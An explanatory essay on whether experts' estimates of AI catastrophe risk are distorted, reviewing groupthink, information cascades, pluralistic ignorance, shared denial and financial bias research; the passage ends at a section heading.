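# Groupthink, fear and financial incentives as explanations for distorted beliefs about AI risk

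## What does it mean to say that beliefs about AI risk are distorted?

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, above all human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The people who build and study AI disagree enormously about how large it is. Many of them state their view as a p(doom), or "probability of doom", their personal estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is. Because argument has not settled the matter, each side now explains the other's estimates by something besides evidence. Skeptics accuse those who warn of catastrophe of groupthink, fear and trying to attract business, and are accused in turn of protecting profits or going along with friends who find the subject ridiculous.

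Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0% to 99.99%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0%, the AI researcher Yann LeCun below 0.01%, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, at 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models), gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things go "really, really badly". In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios reported Amodei's and Hubinger's figures in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That October, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the odds at one in three within ten years, according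 to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) repeats the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%.

These people did not answer the same question. Hubinger meant that everyone would die within ten years. Amodei gave no date, and things can go very badly with most people still alive. Grey and Segerie point out that many experts give no time span, that "doom" can mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that the answers depend heavily on how fast each person assumes AI will advance and how they assume institutions will respond. Time spans also change when the estimates are repeated. Both Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and The Irish Times, in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), turned "within the next decade" into "by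 2030", which cuts the period by more than half.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given two different estimates of the risk. The campaign site If Anyone Builds It quotes him, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, as saying in 2024 that the risk was above 50%. His usual figure is 10–20%. The higher figure is his own impression, and the lower one takes other people's views into account. One expert's estimate can therefore shift by thirty points or more depending on how much weight he gives his colleagues' views.

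### What "biased" can mean

Sometimes the charge is that people say things they do not believe. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that for some people talk of extinction might be a marketing strategy, at least in part. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story from Véliz's book about Louis XI, who had resolved to execute his astrologer but first asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, which saved his life whether or not he believed it. An insincere statement of this kind does not change the speaker's own belief, and private messages or the way the speaker arranges their own affairs might expose it.

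Motivated reasoning is harder to detect than lying. It means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. People look hard for flaws in unwelcome arguments and accept welcome ones with little scrutiny. Véliz means something close to this when she calls predictions "wishful". The newsletter Big Technology insisted in 2026 that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly believe AI could harm humanity. That is a decent reply to the charge of lying, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, which can produce sincere beliefs.

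Groups can also differ in their beliefs because of who joins, stays or leaves, without anyone changing their mind. This is called a selection effect. If 100 people out of 1,000 worry about AI, and they are nine times as likely as the rest to take a job in AI safety, half the people in those jobs will be worriers. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that a belief that AI can change the world draws people into AI research, and that people with a high p(doom) may be more inclined to take up forecasting as a hobby. They add that the forecasting community can be biased even if individual forecasters are not. Selection could also work in the opposite direction among AI researchers, since people who think the technology may kill everyone have a good reason not to build it.

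Strictly speaking, a distorted belief is a sincere belief influenced by something other than evidence of its truth, so lying about AI risk does not count. A group made up mostly of people who already shared a view may not hold distorted beliefs either, although its agreement is weaker evidence than the number of members suggests. People who call beliefs about AI risk distorted rarely say whether they mean lying, selection or motivated reasoning, and each charge requires very different proof. Evidence that a company's staff sincerely hold their views would refute the charge of lying. Evidence that they held the same views before they were hired would count against motivated reasoning on the job and, if anything, support selection.

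### Which fear?

"Fear" also covers several things, the most obvious being fear of AI itself. This fear seems likely to raise estimates of risk, because a frightened person finds disaster easy to picture, but it can also lower them, because people look away from what frightens them. In a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement much concerned with existential risk, one commenter told a doubter of high estimates that the doubt was mostly hidden bias: "You really don't want it to be true". The doubter answered that this was not a fair assumption and that obviously nobody could prove they were free of such a bias. The exchange appears under *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). The accusation might be true, but no reply from the doubter could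 have settled it.

Fear of standing apart from colleagues, or of losing one's place among them, pushes people towards whatever those colleagues already think, so it can raise or lower estimates of AI risk. Someone who privately thinks the risk is 1% is pushed upwards in an office where everyone says 30%, while someone who privately thinks it is 30% is pushed downwards in a department where people laugh at the topic.

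Fear that a rival will build the technology first affects people's actions more than their beliefs. Grey and Segerie describe how one company cuts its safety testing to ship sooner, its competitors come under pressure to do the same, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would like while keeping roughly the same positions in the race. Someone in that race can sincerely hold a p(doom) of 20% and carry on building, though outsiders tend to read this as proof of insincerity. The race may still affect beliefs indirectly, because participants have a reason to justify it. They may find it comfortable to conclude that the danger is small, so racing does little harm, or that the danger is huge and the rival is careless, so they have a duty to race.

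### Four accounts of the same disagreement

Social causes and money could each lead people to either overstate or understate AI risk. People have proposed all four of these explanations.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a social explanation for why people overstate AI risk. They describe the AI safety community as insular, with an echo chamber that can be deafening. This is close to a charge of groupthink, in which members of a close group agree because they value unity over testing their views. The financial explanation for overstatement was popular in September 2026, when many people took Hubinger's post for advertising. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. Turner offers a financial explanation for why people understate the risk, citing tobacco and oil companies as precedents.

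Fewer sources offer the remaining explanation, that social causes make people understate the risk. The closest is Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, which describes mostly left-leaning critics of AI reflexively dismissing the warnings as more scaremongering by oligarchs. The piece suggests that this response fits the critics' own assumptions too easily. It is equally harsh about the other side, calling the people who trade extinction odds a "very, very strange niche community".

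| | Leads to overstating the risk | Leads to understating the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Social causes** | Narayanan and Kapoor: stating a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment to the cause | Talking Points Memo: critics of the industry dismiss warnings by reflex, because dismissal fits what they already assume |
| **Money** | Axios: many took Hubinger's warning for "fear marketing" weeks before Anthropic offered shares to the public | Turner, as RadarOnline reports him: part of the AI industry denies the risk as tobacco firms denied lung cancer |

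Each cell holds a claim that somebody has made about somebody else, not a measurement. Axios did not accept the claim in its own cell, because Hinton, Musk and others had given similar odds for years with no share offering planned. All four explanations can be true at once. A lab might hire worried people, pay them in shares, and sell a product to customers who would rather not hear about the risks.

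### Why nobody can simply check the numbers

One can test a weather forecaster's probabilities without discussing motives, by collecting all the days on which the forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain and checking whether it rained on about one in ten. A forecaster who passes is well calibrated. Miscalibration is a mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen, and it can be detected from the records whether its cause is money, fear or a faulty barometer.

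Extinction can happen only once, so forecasts of it are hard to check against outcomes. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will be compatible with both Hubinger's 10% and LeCun's 0.01%, and if it is not, no one will be left to score the forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock became known for getting experts to state forecasts precisely, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that this is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast concerns the death of all humans. A contributor to the forum thread *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* recalls some forecasters joking, or so the contributor hopes, about betting low on extinction questions because they would never receive a bad score if they were wrong.

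Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions is not a good reason to trust their estimates of rare events. In their example, two forecasters judge separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so overestimates a one-in-a-million event by a factor of ten thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, it would take around a trillion. If F and G judged the same events, the same assumptions would give something nearer a hundred thousand, which is still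 far more than any human forecaster could make.

The logarithmic rule also penalizes errors unevenly. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens takes an infinite penalty, so a forecaster unsure between 0.1% and 5% has a reason to lean towards 5%. The joke about betting low describes an incentive to lean the other way, and neither incentive comes from groupthink or salaries.

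Forecasters can start from a reference class, a set of past cases treated as similar to the case in hand, as an insurer does with drivers from one city. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried different ways of choosing and combining such classes and got starting probabilities for AI-caused extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Forecasting smaller disasters is more promising. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can at least observe the small losses. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting them carries over to the largest ones, since a superintelligent system escaping control may have little in common with a costly software failure.

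### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Proof that an expert holds a high p(doom) because all her friends do would not change the risk itself. Inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it is called the genetic fallacy, and both sides of the argument about AI risk commit it fairly often. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) avoid it in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. They allow that the executives who back a slowdown may have self-serving reasons, but add that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. Big Technology likewise notes that speaking out against AI companies can make a good career, with podcasts and book deals, and that this does not invalidate the warnings.

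The origin of a belief does affect how far other people should rely on it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is heading for catastrophe, and then hears an expert warn of it. If the expert would give that warning with 80% probability when the danger is real and 20% when it is not, the listener should move to about 17%. If the expert's job depends on sounding the alarm, so that the warning would come with 80% probability either way, it carries no information and the listener should stay at 5%. The expert's motive alone does not justify going below 5%. For that, the listener would need a reason to think the expert is less likely to give the warning when the danger is real than when it is not.

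A speaker's motives matter much less when others can check the argument. A bribed mathematician's proof is as good as anyone's if the steps hold. Estimates of p(doom) seldom come with steps that a sceptic could check, and they have no track record either, so the listener has little to go on but trust in the speaker. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* usefully flags the people who build or fund AI systems. The flag is a reason to look for independent support before relying on an estimate, whether it is high or low.

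### An explanation that fits everybody

*Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a good short objection to this style of explanation. It concerned a survey in which specialists estimated a higher risk from AI than superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. One commenter attributed the gap to incentives, since the specialists' job security and status depend on the risk being high. Another replied that such an explanation is "so easy to vary". AI developers gain profits and status if people think the risk is low, so the same argument could explain why they would underestimate it. It could also be applied to nuclear war or climate change without any other alteration.

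The objector only asked for further evidence, and did not deny that motivated reasoning exists or that it might explain part of the gap. That request seems right, and it is harder to meet than it sounds. Showing that a person has a motive is not enough, because nearly everyone in this dispute has one. The evidence has to bear differently on the two sides.

The thread has two small examples of what that would involve. A third participant doubted the point about job security, because people at organisations working on existential risk tend to have skills that other employers want, but thought status was a more reasonable worry. One could look up those people's job prospects. Another participant argued that experts already concerned about AI are more likely to fill in a voluntary survey on it, which would push the reported average up. This participant may be wrong, but explained how the bias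 would arise and in which direction, so a researcher could test the explanation by tracking down the experts who never replied and asking them the same question.

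## How can a group of experts go wrong together without being paid to?

People who attribute a community's beliefs to groupthink rarely explain how the error would arise, and the word now covers several different processes. Psychologists and economists have described at least seven ways capable people can reach a wrong answer together without being paid to. In some of these, people stop thinking critically, while in others they reason well from limited information.

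### Janis and the Bay of Pigs

In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain why President Kennedy's advisers, some of the cleverest people in American government, approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He concluded that members of a close group can want agreement so badly that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. He also read the records of other disasters, including the US Navy's failure to prepare for Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War, and listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group is invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They pressure anyone who expresses doubt, keep quiet about their own doubts and take other people's silence for agreement. Some appoint themselves "mindguards", who shield the leader and the group from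 unwelcome information.

Several of these symptoms appear in the treatment of Arthur Schlesinger, one of the advisers. He sent Kennedy a memorandum strongly objecting to the invasion and then said very little in the meetings. The president's brother Robert took him aside at a birthday party, told him the president had made up his mind, and said, "Don't push it any further." When Kennedy went round the table asking for votes, he did not call on Schlesinger. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, never told the group that three officials outside it also objected.

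Janis thought that cohesion, the members' attachment to one another and to the group, was necessary for groupthink but could not produce it alone. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) lists the other conditions. Some are faults in how the group works, such as isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite answer, no orderly procedure for making decisions, and members who share a background and an ideology. Others are sources of stress, including recent failures, or an outside threat when members have little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

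Janis thought that absorbed norms, rather than fear of punishment, kept these groups in line. In his view, people who feel accepted by a group worry less about speaking out, but they also have fewer doubts to voice because they have adopted its norms. Schlesinger fits this account badly, since he had plenty of doubts. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports Clark McCauley's later review of Janis's cases. In four of six groupthink decisions, McCauley found that the members had come to believe in the policy, but in the other two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, they went along in public without accepting it in private. An anonymous questionnaire would have revealed Schlesinger's doubts, but it would not reveal groupthink in a group whose members had all sincerely persuaded themselves.

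The groups Janis studied also underestimated danger. When Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor, heard that his intelligence staff had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, he joked that the ships might be sailing round the nearest headland. The first symptom on Janis's list is an illusion of invulnerability, which is easier to imagine in an AI company that trusts its own safety measures than in a community that expects extinction. Anyone who applies his theory to the people warning about AI has to drop that symptom, but Janis thought that practically all the symptoms should be present before anyone called it groupthink.

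### What the tests of groupthink found

Janis mostly chose decisions that had ended badly and then looked for symptoms of groupthink, which makes them easy to find. Aldag, a management scholar and long-standing critic of the theory, points out that some people now use "groupthink" for whatever happens in a group before a bad decision, a definition that no bad decision could contradict. In 1992 the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and several colleagues did a more careful study, comparing historians' accounts of ten decisions with a standard profile of groupthink. Their results matched Janis's sorting of his seven original cases into good and bad decision-making. They also found that faults in the organisation and its procedures led groups to seek agreement, while cohesion and stress contributed little.

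Esser also reviewed eleven laboratory studies. Experimenters created cohesion by, for example, grouping friends instead of strangers or telling members that their personalities were compatible. Cohesion made little difference, and in some studies members of the closer groups censored themselves less. A separate analysis of nine experiments found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though it found hints that large groups made worse decisions when their cohesion came from liking one another rather than from commitment to the task.

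The leader's behaviour mattered more. In one experiment, groups whose leader was trained to be directive used less of the available information and suggested fewer solutions. In another, groups tended to adopt the solution that a directive leader announced early, although the members privately agreed with it less. Clear procedures seem to help. The jury that acquitted the carmaker John DeLorean of drug trafficking met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms, and the researchers who studied it credited its methodical way of working.

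Later work also gave the full theory little support. Aldag describes an experiment from 2000 in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions. The results matched two of them and were significantly in the opposite direction for seven. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. Laboratory groups may also be poor copies of real ones, because strangers who have just received a group label may never see themselves as a group.

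The best-known claim of groupthink theory, that close-knit groups think badly, has the weakest support, while its claim about overbearing leaders has held up fairly well. The argument that AI safety researchers must be deluded because they are all friends relies on the weaker claim. Stronger evidence would be that a respected figure usually announces the answer before the discussion begins, or that the group has no regular way of hearing objections. The same test applies to a company whose chief executive has already declared its product safe.

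### How sensible people copy a mistake

In an information cascade, people each follow those before them and so add no new evidence. This requires neither loyalty nor pressure. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper. The referee can't judge the paper perfectly, so the earlier rejection is a reason to reject it again, and a third referee who hears of two rejections has even more reason to do so.

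Their basic model can be restated with AI researchers who decide, one after another, whether to sign a public warning. Each starts out thinking the warning is as likely to be right as wrong, then does some private reading that points to the truth 70% of the time. They can see who has signed and who has refused, but not what anybody read. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they toss a coin.

The first researcher follows her own reading. If the second researcher's reading agrees with her choice, he does the same. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses the coin. Now suppose both have signed, but the third researcher's own reading is that the warning is wrong.

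If the warning is right, the chance that the first two researchers would both sign is 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.595. (The 0.85 is the 70% chance that the second researcher's reading is favourable, plus half of the 30% chance that it is not.) If the warning is wrong, the chance is 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.195. The third researcher had a 30% chance of getting her unfavourable reading if the warning is right, and a 70% chance if it is wrong. Multiplying by these gives 0.1785 and 0.1365, so the warning is still 57% likely to be right, and she should sign. She would have signed whatever her reading was, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her signature and is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after that.

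Two refusals at the start set off a run of refusals in the same way. If one of the first two signs and the other refuses, which happens 21% of the time, their choices cancel and the next person begins afresh. After ten people the chance that no cascade has started is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%. In the long run the chance of ending up in the wrong cascade, where p is the accuracy of each person's reading, is

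(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

With p at 0.7 this comes to 24.7%. Roughly one cascade in four is wrong, although everyone in it has reasoned correctly.

An outsider who sees a thousand signatures and no refusals should therefore be about 75% confident in the warning, only slightly more than the 70% that one person's reading would justify. If 25 researchers had written down what their own reading suggested and counted the results, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The problem is worse when the best-informed person goes first, because the second person then defers at once and the whole field copies one individual. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that it may be better for the most knowledgeable people to speak last, though they find it hard to see how that order would arise on its own.

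Cascades break easily because so little evidence supports them. Suppose that, after the thousandth signature, someone publishes a report that goes against the warning and is right only 65% of the time. A researcher whose own reading also goes against the warning now puts the chance that the warning is right at 41% and refuses to sign. Researchers are now using their own evidence again, so later ones can learn from whether they sign.

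The cascade model fits some kinds of behaviour around AI better than others. It assumes that people see each other's choices but not their reasons, which is roughly true of a signature or a decision to join a company. But researchers also publish arguments, and when everyone can see everyone else's evidence, a long enough run of contrary findings will change the group's mind. A p(doom) figure also reveals more than a yes or a no, and Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by In Ho Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right action when people can choose from a continuous range.

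That protection depends on knowing how much of each figure comes from the person's own evidence. Geoffrey Hinton's usual figure, for example, already takes other people's views into account, so averaging it with his colleagues' figures counts some of their views twice.

Laboratory experiments give another reason for caution. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, notes that participants put too much weight on their own information compared with what they could learn from other players' moves. A person who insists on following her own evidence reveals it to everyone else, so cascades turn out to be fairly rare and short-lived.

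### When people hide what they think

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately doubt a view but each wrongly thinks the others hold it. Aldag traces the idea to the psychologist Richard Schanck, who wrote about it forty years before Janis. It is also one explanation for the experiment in which people sat still in a room filling with smoke because everyone else looked calm. Schlesinger recalled that the Bay of Pigs meetings had "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". Even Kennedy, Rusk and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had very different assumptions about the plan, according to Janis, and each could have discovered this by asking the others.

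In pluralistic ignorance, people misjudge what others in their group believe, and a researcher can measure that mistake directly. Suppose 60% of the staff at a laboratory privately think that AI risk is serious, but the average employee guesses that only 20% of colleagues think so. A researcher can find this gap by anonymously surveying employees about their own views and their colleagues' views. The same mistake could just as easily occur in a safety organisation where many staff privately doubt that the risk is serious.

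In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants or thinks because of what others would say. An expert can do this without being wrong about anyone else's opinion. For instance, she may hide her doubts because she knows the director does not share them, even though she knows her colleagues do. Her own belief is not distorted, but colleagues who take her at her word may form a distorted one.

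Kuran was especially interested in how suddenly public opinion can turn when people have been hiding their views. In a hypothetical department of ten people who all privately doubt the official position, one will say so regardless. The others will speak only after enough colleagues have done so. Two of them need to hear two others first, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine, respectively. One person speaks and nobody joins in. But if one of the people who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, she speaks too. There are then two dissenters, which is enough for the next person to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken. Public dissent has gone from 10% to 100% although nobody's opinion of the official position has changed.

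An information cascade can also collapse quickly, but its members sincerely thought the majority was probably right until new evidence came along. People who have falsified their preferences can change what they say without new evidence about AI, once they see a sign that it has become safer to speak. If a famous scientist resigned and a rush of similar statements followed, the others might have learned something from the resignation, or they might have thought the same for years.

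### How discussion and repetition push opinions further

People who discuss a question tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, an effect called group polarisation. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French students to discuss President de Gaulle and then Americans. The students started out fairly favourable to de Gaulle and fairly hostile to Americans, and discussion strengthened both attitudes. People in such groups mostly hear arguments for the side that most of them favour, and they may also want to seem at least as committed as the others.

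A group is sometimes right to become more confident after a discussion. Suppose five people start from even odds on some claim about AI, and each then finds evidence that justifies 60% confidence. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, together they justify 88%. If all five people have read the same essay, they should stay at 60%. But if they forgot that they shared a source, their opinions could shift as much as the first group's. An observer who measured only opinions before and after the discussion couldn't tell the two cases apart without knowing where the arguments came from.

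Polarisation can affect either side of the AI debate. If selection fills one office with worried people and another with doubters, discussion will tend to raise the first office's estimates of the risk and lower the second's. The change usually persists when people later give their opinions alone, so an anonymous survey would not remove it.

Repetition can have a similar effect on people who never discuss anything with each other. People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1999 Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this habit can spread a belief through a society, a process they called an availability cascade. Someone makes a vivid claim about a danger and others repeat it. The repetition makes the danger easier to picture and so more plausible, which leads more people to repeat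 the claim. Some do so because they have come to believe it, and others because doubting it would make them look callous or ignorant. Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, journalists and others who know how to start and sustain this process.

"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation", by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, uses Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside an old chemical dump, as one of its main examples. Kuran and Sunstein argued that public alarm there in the late 1970s went well beyond the evidence of harm. An availability cascade about AI would make estimates of risk rise with news coverage and fall when attention moved elsewhere, even in months with no relevant discovery. Private opinion would rise too, though probably by less than public opinion, since some people would repeat the claim for appearances. But coverage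 and evidence often arrive together. A serious accident with an AI system would be widely reported and would also be a good reason to change one's mind.

### Why denial can be contagious

Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, built a model in which people see all the relevant evidence and still go wrong together. Members of a group working on a joint project all receive the same news about its prospects. Nobody has private information, so they can't learn anything from watching each other and a cascade can't start. When the news is bad, each person can accept it or find a way to forget it or explain it away. Denial feels better at the time, because people enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure, but it later keeps them working on something they should have given up.

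Denial spreads when one person's denial makes the others worse off. If traders at a bank keep buying bad loans after the warning signs appear, a colleague who faces the facts has to accept both that the loans are bad and that the people around her are making the losses bigger. This makes the truth more painful and gives her more reason to avoid it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. The reverse happens when one person's optimism helps the others. In a sports team, a teammate who ignores the score and keeps running improves everyone's chances, which makes the bad news easier for the others to accept.

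A numerical example using Bénabou's equations shows that the same people with the same news can settle into either realism or denial. Suppose a project is worth 1 to each member if its prospects are good and −1 if they are bad, the news is good 90% of the time, and the effort of working on it counts as −0.3. Half of each person's result depends on their own work and half on everyone else's. Looking forward to a result counts 0.7 as much as the result itself. Assume also that there is no discounting of the future and no direct penalty for self-deception. The loss from ignoring bad news is then 1.15 per person, whatever the others do. If the others face the facts, the comfort of ignoring the news is worth only 1.05, so each person does better to face them too. If the others are in denial, the comfort is worth 1.26, so each person does better to ignore the news as well. Any one of them working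 alone would have faced the facts.

For some range of sensitivity to hope and dread, both states are stable whenever

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

Here q is the chance of good news, θ_H and θ_L are the values of the project after good and bad news, and 1 − α is the share of a person's result that depends on the others. In the example, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.5. The right side grows with the damage that colleagues can do and with how much a person's result depends on them. Bénabou concludes that shared denial is most likely in groups that are hard to leave, and around new and complex technologies that usually pay off but carry a small chance of disaster.

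Money is one source of that dependence on others. Employees may hold company stock, have a pension invested in it, or receive bonuses tied to the same market. Before Enron collapsed, its employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock, and most never moved their money out, although they could have at nearly any point. Friendships, professional reputation and skills that are useless elsewhere also create this dependence. A researcher at a frontier lab may have equity that has not fully vested and a circle of friends who all work there. In the model, both give her a reason to look away from bad news. Taking away the equity would weaken that reason but not remove it, so her optimism may come from both money and the group.

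Some dangers link people's fates even if they have never met. Bénabou gives the example of global warming, which no individual can do much about or get away from, and an AI catastrophe would be at least as hard to escape. Within an organisation, staff tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial, because a worker may lose her job if her manager is deluded, while the manager loses little if the worker is. This agrees with the experiments on directive leaders, although the reason is different.

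The evidence for the model is mostly indirect. In experiments where people received news about how their IQ ranked, they responded too weakly to bad news and somewhat more accurately to good news. The bias disappeared when the ranks were random and therefore unrelated to their IQ. Bénabou also cites mortgage managers who bought houses for themselves at the peak of the housing bubble as a sign that their optimism was sincere. He acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. Case studies of collapsed companies have the same weakness as Janis's studies of disasters.

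The model explains more naturally why people play down AI risk than why they exaggerate it, since the people in it ignore bad news. Two extensions could help explain exaggeration. An earlier version of the paper, according to its abstract, also covers what Bénabou calls "fatalism and collective resignation". And people who hate disappointment more than they enjoy hope would have a reason to ignore good news, which would produce shared pessimism, though Bénabou considers this case less realistic.

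### What each mechanism would leave behind

Bénabou suggests two ways to tell sincere denial from other explanations. People who conform because they fear the boss should act on their real beliefs when no one is watching, and a cascade should weaken once privately held evidence is made available to everyone. People in sincere denial would keep their beliefs in both cases. The table lists similar clues for all seven mechanisms, several of which may be at work in the same group.

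| Mechanism | Private and public opinion | Traces in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Most members believe the group's view, and some only go along with it | Minutes record few alternatives, objections fail to reach the leader, and discussion narrows after the leader speaks |
| Information cascade | People sincerely trust the majority over their own evidence | Early choices predict later ones, latecomers add no new reasons, and modest public news breaks the agreement |
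| Pluralistic ignorance | Private doubt is common, and each doubter thinks it is rare | Guesses about colleagues' views differ widely from colleagues' anonymous answers |
| Preference falsification | People say things in public that they reject in private | Answers change with anonymity, and many people switch at once when speaking becomes safer |
| Group polarisation | Both move further in the direction the group already leaned | Opinions recorded before and after discussion grow more extreme, even when the arguments share one source |
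| Availability cascade | Both rise with publicity, public opinion probably more | Estimates follow news coverage in periods without new evidence |
| Bénabou's shared denial | Both are sincerely too optimistic | People with the same evidence read it differently according to their stakes, back their view with their own money, and follow their leaders' outlook |

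## How does money change what experts say and believe?

Money can distort expert opinion even when nobody takes a bribe. It can lead experts to lie or to talk themselves into a convenient view, and it lets employers and funders select people who already hold one. They may also decide which questions get studied, so even honest researchers may end up answering a lopsided set.

When a company chooses which questions its researchers study, their work can mislead readers even if their reasoning is sound. Suppose there are 20 open questions about whether an AI model is safe, and half have worrying answers while half have reassuring ones. If the company funds ten sound studies and eight are on questions with reassuring answers, 80% of the published findings will be reassuring, compared with 50% of the answers overall. Contracts that keep people quiet can also skew what the public hears, which was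 the worry about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements with departing staff.

### One accident, two sides

The best-known evidence that a small stake can change a sincere opinion comes from experiments in the 1990s by the economists George Loewenstein and Linda Babcock and their colleagues. Pairs of students read the same 27 pages about a collision in Texas between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. The experimenters told them that a judge had read the same file and set an award, which stayed secret until the end. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the award and said what settlement would be fair.

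The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award applied. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that in one version $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the students, so the real stakes of the entire lawsuit were ten dollars.

Students who played the motorcyclist nevertheless judged the case differently from those who played the driver. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports the results of the 1993 experiment, which had 160 participants. On average, the motorcyclists' guess at the award was $14,527 higher than the drivers', and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Both gaps are large relative to the judge's award of $30,560. Each side also remembered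 more of the arguments in its own favour and expected a judge to find them stronger.

The students had little reason to lie. The other side never saw their guesses, so inflating them could not help in bargaining, and they earned a bonus for guessing accurately. In some versions the bonus was only a dollar. But Stark and Milyavsky also describe an experiment in which students playing prosecutors and defence lawyers could earn 100 euros for correctly predicting a court's ruling, and their predictions still favoured their own side.

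Pairs with a wider gap between their guesses were more likely to end without a deal. This did not prove that the bias caused the failure, since stubborn people might both exaggerate their case and refuse to compromise. In 1995 Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues therefore varied when people learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the file, and the others only after they had read it, guessed the award and judged what was fair. According to Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, those who knew their roles from the start were more biased, settled less often and took longer to reach a deal. Babcock and her colleagues had expected this because it is easier for people to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made.

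Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their roles first. But the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis, which weighs rival hypotheses, shifted most of the support to the hypothesis of no effect. They still considered the replication a success. The effect on settlements therefore seems less well established than the effect on opinions, which Stark and Milyavsky replicated among 468 law students who played the two sides' lawyers.

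A researcher who studies AI risk before a lab hires her is like the students who read the file before they were given a side, while one who learns about the subject on the job is more like the students who already had one. The comparison is limited because the experimenters assigned roles at random, whereas AI researchers choose their employers. Some lawyers who are overconfident in real cases may have chosen their side because they already believed in it, and the same problem affects any comparison between a lab's staff and its critics.

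The experiments also don't show how the bias changes when someone has a fortune at stake instead of ten dollars. It may grow, but researchers at a lab also have years to think and at least some colleagues who will argue with them, which could reduce it.

### Can people correct for their own interests?

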